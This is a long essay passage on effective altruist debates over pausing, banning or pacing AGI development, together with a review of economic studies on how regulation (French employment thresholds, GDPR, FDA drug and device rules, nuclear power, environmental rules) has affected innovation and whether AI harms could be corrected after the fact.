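That funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation closely associated with effective altruism, according to Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance*. Its Abundance and Growth Fund has at least $120 million to spend over three years on speeding up economic growth and scientific progress. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) argues that growing regulation, even when well-intentioned, creates artificial scarcity and slows progress.

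The organisation had already given almost $27 million to campaigns for looser housing rules, and the fund may also support reform of clinical trials, building permits and occupational licences. The fund's founders complain that public research agencies prefer safe, incremental projects to riskier ones that might transform a field. They want higher variance, in the sense used in the argument from experimentation.

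The same organisation pays for a great deal of AI safety research. Its grants for technical safety work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), while the growth fund's minimum budget is $40 million a year. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, made some of the early housing grants and was at first sceptical of the AI work. He writes that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow, but now increasingly treats rapid progress as the default. Coefficient Giving has since put one manager, Caleb Watney, in charge of both the growth fund and its work on US AI policy.

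William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, argues that growth can itself reduce existential risk. In the chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays still. A civilization that had stopped inventing in the 1920s would have kept burning fossil fuels because it had no clean alternatives. One that stopped today might know how to engineer pathogens but never develop good defences against them.

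Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stagnant society has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is only 14%. A society that accepts a 1% chance each year for 50 years and then becomes safe has a 60% chance of lasting that long. MacAskill's concern for the distant future therefore gives him a reason to want growth as well as caution. It could even be a reason to want AGI, if AGI is the quickest way to get the defences and is unlikely to cause the catastrophe itself.

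### What people ask for

The best-known demand for a ban comes from outside the movement, from Yudkowsky and Soares, who belong to the allied rationalist community that gathers on LessWrong. They think humanity would get only one try at superintelligence, and they want a treaty that places the most powerful computer chips under international monitoring. In their book they suggest that nobody should be allowed to operate more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspection. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

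The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not specify how to enforce the prohibition. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, writes that he offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies and none signed. He wants binding standards like the FDA's, under which companies could still build powerful but controllable AI to do science and cure diseases.

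The campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of one of its conferences, participants lobbied in teams that combined technical and policy expertise. They also held a protest, which built solidarity but attracted limited outside attention.

Effective altruists debated a pause in September 2023, in a series of essays listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Earlier that year, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend that request as it stood. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden jump when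 it ended. The laboratories most likely to comply would also lose ground to the rest.

Some participants preferred to delay the pause until just before AI became dangerous. Safety researchers would then have more advanced models to study, and the leading developer could pause to work on safety until its rivals had almost caught up, which would give it almost two years if it had a two-year lead. But nobody may know how close the danger is or how large the lead is.

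David Manheim instead proposed a monitoring agency like the FDA, which would approve small models quickly and examine the most capable ones closely. Development of those models could stop until the agency was ready. Rob Bensinger, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, agreed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) that the world needed a pause on large training runs, through an agreement among countries and international companies.

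Pacing would slow development but not necessarily stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, has proposed "if-then commitments". If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, its developer would need strong safeguards before going further. The speed of development would then depend on how quickly the developer could produce them.

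Other effective altruists try to make AI safer from inside the laboratories. Denkenberger (2025) judged in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* that a safety-minded person does more good than harm by joining even one of the less safe laboratories to work on safety, despite the risk that the job will corrupt their values. The value of such work depends on how much influence the safety staff have, and hiring them may make the laboratory more competitive.

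Opponents of a pause have several reasons. Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), thought a global pause was unlikely and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. She also expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries outside the pause, which they could do remotely. She argued that safety researchers needed advanced models to experiment on.

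Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary halt would become permanent, as he thought had happened with some restrictions on genetic engineering. In a comment on Denkenberger's poll, he supported leaving AI almost unregulated for now because he considered existing systems about as risky as smartphones or less risky. He has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

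Quintin Pope was most worried that AI would concentrate power in governments and large companies. He did not object to every pause. He thought a pause that bound all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce concentration by letting others catch up, but that binding only half of them would probably increase it. After the debate, Manheim concluded that the participants disagreed mainly about what would happen, and much less about values. People who expected AI to be fairly easy to control opposed a pause, while most pessimists seemed willing to accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

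### What the surveys found

Denkenberger ran his poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025 because people on each side were claiming that effective altruists belonged to the other. He received 39 votes on AI policy:

| Preferred policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
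| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US laboratory | 5% |

About three in five respondents wanted to stop or pause AI, immediately or under some condition. Yet when 27 people answered a separate question, roughly 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI laboratory in some role, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. Someone could hold both views if they thought that a government should stop everyone but that one person's resignation would achieve little.

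The poll's sample was tiny and self-selected. A Forum member who reposted Tegmark's essay complained that the poll included no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy. This member thought the movement's money and influence favoured racing to superintelligence, and had largely stopped identifying as an effective altruist for that reason.

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does AI safety research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. A reader who examined the data found that support was around 55% among researchers who had published a paper and around 75% among those who had not.

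The effective altruists in the survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk and existential risk, but predicted that their fellow members would rate the two risks highest. They still considered AI risk a promising cause. The public argument about AI evidently gives even the movement's own members a distorted picture of it.

Concern is greater among people who work on existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the answers of 59 people attending a meeting on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

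On average, these respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on work on AI escaping human control, while 73% wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Many people who fear AI thus share Thiel's fear of tyranny. One commenter on the survey objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle, which he thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

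### Why AGI is an exception

Effective altruists can accept the usual case for trial and error for most inventions, because the chance that a trial will end all further trials is practically zero. Those who want to restrict AGI believe that with AGI this chance is several per cent or more, so they can consistently want more experimental medicine and fewer experiments with superintelligence.

Critics can reply that frightened people always consider the newest technology an exception. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper, perhaps in jest, that machines would one day replace humanity as the dominant form of life, and that people should destroy every machine immediately. A society that followed his advice would have lost most of modern medicine and industry. Critics can therefore charge supporters of an AGI ban with inconsistency, because the same reasoning would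 have stopped earlier technologies that proved beneficial.

One can test this by applying the reasoning to those technologies, using what people knew at the time. Railways, vaccination and electric power all frightened people, and each killed some. But a railway accident could not credibly have destroyed civilization, so a rule against serious risks of global ruin would not have restricted railways.

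Genetic engineering is a harder case, because a modified organism might have spread and nobody could be sure what it would do. Biologists suspended some experiments in 1974, then met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. The same sort of reasoning did stop some beneficial research, but the delay was short because the biologists had a way to resume. If governments had demanded near-certain proof of safety before allowing the work, people with diabetes might have waited decades for the new insulin.

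AI has had its own false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence that the smaller versions had been misused. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4, the limit proposed in the 2023 letter, without causing an existential catastrophe. During the Pause Debate, some people even wanted to return to the systems that preceded GPT-4. Their policy would have prevented much useful AI and most of what researchers have learned from studying it.

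Advocates of a ban can answer that they fear superintelligence, which nobody has yet tried, and that stopping early leaves a margin for error. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating every step towards superintelligence as equally dangerous. Butler was arguably right that machines might one day rival people, but destroying the machines of 1863 would still have been a terrible mistake. A policy based on the exception needs evidence about the systems it would stop and a way to lift the restriction if they turn out to be safe.

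### The "safe stasis fallacy"

People inside the movement have criticised the assumption that doing without a technology is the safe choice. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post that calls this an important error among some effective altruists, argues that society keeps changing even if technology is frozen. For example, opponents of nuclear power unintentionally increased coal burning by delaying reactors while demand for electricity kept growing.

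Even if nobody trained a better AI model, companies would keep finding new uses for existing ones. AI-assisted disinformation and the automation of many jobs would continue, but society might lack the extra productivity that could have paid for a basic income or other help for the people affected. Even rolling back five years of progress would probably not remove the pressure on artists and writers.

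AI would keep improving during a pause on large training runs. Chips would become faster and training methods more efficient, so a fixed limit on computing power would permit more capable models every year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, perhaps until it applied to ordinary laptops. Campaigners who want a pause to last for decades therefore also need a plan for hardware and research.

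None of this proves that continuing AI development is safer than stopping it. The post describes a choice between two sets of risks, and says people can recognise the dangers of stagnation and still prefer to shut development down. The comparison with coal is also limited, because power companies replaced reactors with something dirtier, while a country that gave up superintelligence might rely on human researchers and weaker AI, which would probably be slower but need not be more dangerous.

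Denkenberger compares the risks using a simple example in which existential risks from other causes total 0.1% a year and developing AGI now carries a 10% risk. A ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of other risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI to below 9%. The comparison assumes that AGI would remove the other risks. Michael Dickens, another Forum contributor, thought it very unclear whether AI would raise or lower those risks, since widely available AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

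### Accepting the argument from experimentation in full

Someone can believe that progress depends on many varied trials and still support any of these policies on AGI, but the belief would affect the details. A supporter of a ban who holds this belief would define superintelligence narrowly and leave companies free to develop AI for single tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. They would also want lighter rules in medicine, energy and housing, because other inventions would have to provide the growth that superintelligence might have brought. Their greatest difficulty would be Hanson's point about worldwide rules, which is that with no country outside the ban, nobody could learn from a different policy. The treaty would therefore need regular reviews and clear conditions for ending the ban.

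A supporter of a pause would use it to run experiments on existing models. Governments could fund many competing approaches to safety and exempt research that doesn't require larger models. The pause would end on a fixed date unless governments voted to renew it, so officials could not prolong it by failing to decide.

With pacing, developers could run more trials at each level of capability before moving to the next. If ten laboratories each tried a different safeguard on models of similar strength, they could compare results and copy the best safeguard while failures were still small. Rules meant to encourage this would require a level of safety and let each laboratory choose how to reach it.

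People who work on safety inside laboratories would worry that if most of them work for a few companies and use similar methods, they may all miss the same fault. In a survey by AE Studio, alignment researchers generally did not think that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well. A believer in experimentation would therefore want laboratories to publish their safety results, including failures, and donors to support unpopular ideas outside the laboratories.

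An opponent of any pause would treat each new AI system as another trial whose faults people can find and correct. Such an opponent needs to say what evidence would show that the trials had become too dangerous. Barnett answers that he would change the rules once AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, became significantly better. He would then make developers liable for harm and give AIs rights to own property and make contracts, though he already worried that such policies might constrain AI too much.

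## What studies find regulation has cost in innovation

Economists cannot count the inventions that a rule prevented, so they estimate how many there would have been without it, usually by comparing the firms or products the rule covers with similar ones it does not cover. Comparing strict countries with lenient ones can mislead, because the countries differ in many other ways and innovative countries may be less inclined to adopt strict rules. The better studies therefore look for cases where the rules change sharply and little else does.

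Even these studies mostly count patents, new products or new firms, which are rough measures of progress. They also rarely put a value on what the rule was meant to protect, so a large loss of innovation does not by itself show that a rule was a mistake.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French firms stay just below 50. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether these firms also avoid inventing things, since a successful invention would make them grow.

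Economists matched tax records to patents for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with firm size, dropped just below 50 employees, and rose more slowly after that. British and American data did not show the slower rise. Because firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's products grew for reasons outside its control, as when China began buying many more cars. A 10% larger market normally led exporters to file about 1.1% more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

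Aghion and colleagues modeled the duties as a tax on profits to estimate their effect on the whole economy. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a tax of about 2.6% and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After a century, the economy would be about 9% smaller than it would have been at the higher rate. This supports the claim that small losses compound over generations, though a loss of that size is far from stagnation. The 5.7% figure is a model estimate rather than a count of missing patents, and it doesn't include whatever workers gained from the councils and committees.

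The losses were in minor inventions. Among the tenth of patents that later inventors cited most, the drop in patenting by firms just below 50 employees was barely visible. The result was similar when the economists measured novelty by comparing each patent's text with the text of earlier patents. An improvement that would take a firm from 48 employees to 51 may not be worth the duties that begin at 50, but one that would take it to 200 probably is. Firms near the threshold that still innovate therefore have a reason to attempt something big.

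This weakens the argument that regulation mainly destroys the best ideas. If progress depended only on the best trial, the French duties would have done almost no harm. But minor inventions are valuable too, as they were in watchmaking, and allowing for both major and minor inventions reduced the estimated loss only from 5.7% to 5.3%.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a study by Griffith and Macartney (2014) found the opposite. It compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries and found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. The two results could both be right. The French duties make growth more expensive, but a very successful invention can easily cover the expense. Job protection makes it expensive to dismiss staff when a project fails, and radical projects fail more often.

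### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people more control over their personal data and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever was larger. App developers had to pay for legal advice and data protection officers, and many earned less from targeted advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019.

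About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%. The departures probably mattered little to users, because those apps accounted for only about 3% of all use.

The missing new apps mattered more, because developers had little idea in advance which of them would succeed. By Janßen and colleagues' account, the law prevented nearly half of new apps, almost regardless of their promise. The new apps' share of use fell by almost as much, 45%. It would have fallen much less if developers had been able to predict success, because the law would then have discouraged mainly weak ideas. Developers do seem to have had a little foresight, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell somewhat less, by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually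 lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

The study's main weakness, which its authors admit, is that it has no control group, because the GDPR applies to any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is. Apps by developers in countries such as India and Japan left the store at about the same rate as European ones. That could mean the law affected everyone, or that the departures had another cause.

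Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google, rather than the GDPR, caused the drop in apps. In December 2017 the company announced that all apps would soon have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out its first large removal of outdated apps in ten years. The number of apps in its store fell by more than 116,000 on a single day that March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store stayed level when the law took effect.

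This objection greatly weakens the figures for departures but affects the figures for new apps less. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. But Apple began rejecting apps made from commercial templates in 2017, so the GDPR may not explain all of that fall.

A 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues gives more direct evidence of a smaller effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one because of it. The survey missed developers who had already left the business. The law was meant to protect privacy, and the share of new apps asking for access to sensitive information fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend.

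### New drugs after 1962

The most famous estimate of how much regulation reduces innovation comes from Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The paper found that the 1962 drug amendments, which made companies prove that a drug worked, caused a marked fall in innovation. A table from the paper, reproduced by Stanford University, shows that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

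The drug market might have changed for other reasons, so Peltzman built a model that tracked the number of new drugs before 1962 and used it to predict how many would have appeared without the law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a web page by critics of the FDA, reports that the model predicted 41 a year. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

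His method attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The FDA and others argued that companies had used up the easiest discoveries. Critics of the agency replied that innovation had fallen much further in the United States than elsewhere, which a worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain. The larger American decline is a good reason to think that the law reduced innovation, but innovation also fell abroad, so the law probably did not cause the whole decline.

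A count of drugs also gives the loss of a useless pill the same weight as the loss of a cure. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of them, about 31%, ineffective. If the same share of drugs with new ingredients had been useless and the law had stopped only those, about 29 new drugs a year would still have reached the market. The actual figure was 16. This rough comparison suggests that removing ineffective drugs explains only part of the decline.

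Loosening a drug rule can discourage innovation. *Peltzman Revisited* examines what happened when American regulators made it easier to sell generic copies of existing medicines. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, but innovation suffered, presumably because inventors expected to earn less once the copies arrived. Consumers still gained more than they lost. The paper also finds unprecedented net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020.

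### Medical devices moved to lighter review

Medical devices allow a better test, because the FDA has relaxed the rules for some types and not others. It puts devices in three classes by risk. A company usually needs clinical evidence to get a Class III device approved. For Class II it normally has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class I it generally just registers its factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, meeting the FDA's requirements cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

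The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as soft contact lenses, to a less strictly regulated class, and companies can seldom predict when. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these types with similar ones that were not moved. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and applications for new devices rose by 140% to more than 300%, depending on the comparison group. Later inventors also cited the new patents more often. Applications rose by about 850% among companies with the least FDA experience and by about 50% among those with the most, which suggests that having to learn the procedure had kept newcomers out.

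Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were tiny. A 600% increase in new companies meant that a type of device attracted about seven in a decade instead of one. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, gives the absolute figures from an earlier version of the study. Each type gained about 15 patents a year, from a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices, from a base of 0.5.

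Moving devices from Class III to Class II had no clear effect on serious injuries, though hospitalisations may have risen. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. Rogers attributes the fall to liability. Companies could use FDA clearance as a defence in court. They lost that defence when a device moved to Class I, which gave them a stronger reason to prevent injuries.

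Two further results fit this explanation. As Shavell's theory predicts, safety improved most at large firms, which cannot easily escape damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had already lost the defence, safety did not change. But injuries were few, and deaths averaged only 0.2 a year per device type before the move to Class I, so the apparent fall in deaths depends on very few cases.

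These findings apply only to established devices that the FDA already considered safe enough for lighter review. Even among those, Rogers estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II worsened its safety record if it had been in use for less than about 30 years, and improved it if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. The gains in innovation were largest for the younger types, so relaxing the rules where it would increase innovation most would also be the most dangerous.

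### How testing can enlarge a market

Rules that require trials can also help new products by showing buyers which ones work. Suppose half of all new designs for a medical implant would bring benefits worth 100 and the other half would do harm worth 120. A doctor who cannot tell them apart expects an average loss of 10 and should refuse them all, so the good designs never sell. If a trial costing 10 per design identifies the good half, the average value of a design, after paying for the trial, rises from zero to 40. Companies could run such trials without a law, but buyers may not trust a seller who decides which results to publish.

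*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared European and American regulation of heart stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. Manufacturers could sell stents in the EU after less testing than the United States required. The results suggested that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests, although the tests also raised costs and delayed sales. In the economists' model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that would maximise the combined gains of buyers and sellers, while the EU would have benefited from more testing. A 2015 draft of the paper put the possible European gain at 20% and found that without any information from testing, the risk would have closed the market.

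These numbers depend on a model of one dangerous kind of device. They are compatible with the gains from lighter review of older devices, because testing is most useful when nobody knows how good a product is and much less useful after doctors have used it for decades. Grennan and Town also found that monitoring products after sale could bring further gains.

### Nuclear power

Critics of AI regulation often say in passing that regulators killed nuclear power and should not be allowed to do the same to AI. American regulators certainly made reactors more expensive. They added many requirements during the 1970s, sometimes while plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign or replace finished work.

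In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Some American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. American reactors still under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost roughly $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much less in France and fell in South Korea.

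Critics of regulation can cite this comparison to argue that reactors stay affordable where the rules are stable. Defenders can reply that France and South Korea regulated reactors too, and kept costs down by building the same designs repeatedly. Because the countries differed in their rules, designs and electricity companies, the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

It also leaves out interest, which makes delay look cheaper than it is. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8%, it owes roughly $6 billion when the plant opens. If the same work takes ten years, it owes about $7.5 billion.

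Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of building American nuclear plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radioactive material if the reactor fails, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

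This is strong evidence that poor construction management also raised costs. It does not show exactly how much of the increase regulation caused, because the cost of a rule can appear under another heading. If workers stand idle while they wait for an inspector, the accounts show low productivity. American companies were also already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as electricity use grew more slowly and interest rates rose. Regulation was probably a major cause of the industry's decline, but the evidence does not show that it was the only one.

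The harm from having fewer reactors depends on what replaced them. Per unit of electricity, coal causes several hundred times as many deaths as nuclear power, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's closure of more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost €3–8 billion a year, mainly because of deaths from air pollution. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The study covered the closure of working reactors, so its estimate does not measure the cost of stricter rules for new ones.

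Critics of regulation take this as proof that caution can cause deaths, and for nuclear power they seem to be right. Supporters of safety rules can reply that the rules may be part of why Western reactors have caused few deaths. They can also cite Taleb and colleagues' point that a reactor accident is local.

The AI industry might recover from a bad rule sooner than the nuclear industry, which weakens the comparison between them. A reactor takes years to build and needs specialised suppliers and workers, who leave for other jobs when orders stop. Training an AI model usually takes months, and the software and research remain afterwards. However, a developer could waste a lot of money if the rules changed during a large training run, as builders did when regulators changed the requirements for half-finished reactors.

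### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that regulation can increase innovation. In a 1995 article, he and Claas van der Linde observed that pollution is often wasted material, and that firms overlook ways to save it until a rule forces them to look. For example, pesticides and fertilisers from Dutch flower growers were leaking into soil and water. The growers began growing flowers in water and rock wool in closed greenhouses, which reduced the leaks and improved the flowers. Porter and van der Linde wanted strict performance standards.

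Economists distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation causes some innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. Critics of the strong version ask why a firm would need a law to make it do something profitable. Managers do miss profitable opportunities, but to justify a rule on that basis, officials would have to know that a whole industry was missing them.

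The evidence for the weak version is good. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared firms covered by the EU's carbon market with similar firms outside it. The market increased the covered firms' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing their patenting of other technologies. The study cannot show that the new inventions repaid what the firms spent on emissions.

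The form of a rule can also affect what people invent. Until 1990, American law in effect required new coal plants to install devices that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp (2003) found in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that inventors made these devices cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. After Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, inventors began to improve removal too, because each extra tonne a plant captured now saved it money.

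There is much less support for the strong version. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, compared factories in American counties that faced stricter air-quality rules with factories elsewhere. They estimated that the rules reduced the productivity of polluting factories by 4.8%. The estimate leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so the rules may well have been worthwhile, but any gains within the factories did not offset the costs of compliance.

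### What AI rules have cost so far

The figures for AI are mostly estimates of compliance costs by people who have taken a side in the dispute. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute put the cost of complying with existing AI regulation at between $4 billion and $177 billion. That range is so wide that it gives little idea of the likely cost.

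Rinehart also calculated that a reporting rule the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 might take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $114,000, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a $100 million model. The article multiplies such burdens across dozens of rules and tens of thousands of companies. This rule would have applied only to the few companies that train the largest models or run the largest computing clusters.

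In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, predicted that the EU's draft AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It used figures from a study for the European Commission. The researchers who conducted that study objected that their highest cost estimate applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that did not already meet any of the law's requirements.

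No causal study has yet established what the EU AI Act or the American state laws have done to investment or to the number of new AI companies. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Meanwhile, investment in AI was rising quickly for other reasons, which could hide a moderate loss. The EU's law also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so economists will have trouble finding an unaffected group for comparison, as they did with the GDPR.

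Thresholds in AI laws may eventually provide a better test. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. Some of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If many developers stop just below one of these thresholds, as French firms do at 49 employees, economists could estimate how much the duties discourage growth. But there may be too few companies near the thresholds to make that estimate.

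### Which projects the rules removed

The rules in these studies differed greatly in how many trials they prevented and in which ones:

| Rule | Effect on the number of trials | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| French duties at 50 employees | 5.7% less innovation, according to a model | Minor inventions |
| GDPR | Up to 47% fewer new apps, though the cause is disputed | Successful and unsuccessful apps almost equally |
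| 1962 drug amendments | New drugs fell from 42 to 16 a year, partly for other reasons | Useless drugs and probably many useful ones |
| Class III review of established devices | Less than half as many patents as under lighter review | Mostly projects by inexperienced firms |
| EU carbon market | Up to 10% more low-carbon patents | No loss found in other technologies |

None of these rules clearly stopped only bad projects. American stent testing probably came closest, because it gave doctors information they could not easily get elsewhere. Prior approval seems to do the most damage when a regulator keeps demanding the same evidence for products people already understand.

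Whether a rule hurts the boldest projects most depends on what makes the rule expensive. The French duties cost about the same whatever a firm invents, so a major invention can easily cover them. Prior approval usually costs more for a new kind of product because officials have nothing to compare it with. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes a study of 30 years of FDA data by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School. She found that the first device of its kind spent about 34% longer in approval than the second. The delay cost the first device's maker about 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue.

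A loss of 7% would not stop a company that expected an enormous success, but it might persuade a small company to copy an existing device. The pioneer also has to teach officials how to judge the new technology, which benefits its competitors. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by publishing its testing requirements early. In drugs, however, the approval process can favour whoever comes first, according to the Smith School of Business article.

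AI rules based on computing power would reverse the French pattern by exempting small projects and burdening the largest and most ambitious ones.

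## Whether harm from AI can be corrected after it happens

If people can correct any harm that the largest AI projects do, rules that burden those projects most are hard to justify, because the ruin calculation supports caution only when a failure is irreversible.

To correct a harm, people have to notice it, trace it to its cause, stop it, and repair what remains. This is how people have dealt with damage to the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly. Other researchers traced the loss to chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. The repair is working because only a few companies made the gases, and the gases eventually break down. The Antarctic ozone layer should recover in the 2060s.

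Noticing a harm quickly matters most if the harm is growing. A thief who copies a file and leaves does about as much damage whether the owner finds out after one day or after seventy. But a harm that doubles every week is about 1,000 times larger after seventy days.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people can correct AI's harms. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and recommends resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

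*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the argument. A new AI ability affects society only at the end of a long chain of events. A company has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Each step in the chain gives people a chance to notice a fault and respond. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades and says of catastrophic risk, "We have work to do but we're on track."

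Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. For instance, a system with a better algorithm would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients.

Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, since a criminal can use a new ability the day it appears. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes this and relies on resilience instead. When the internet let 15-year-olds bring down major websites, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report weaknesses, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding certain flaws, and defenders gained from them because they knew their own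 systems best. In biology, an attacker with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

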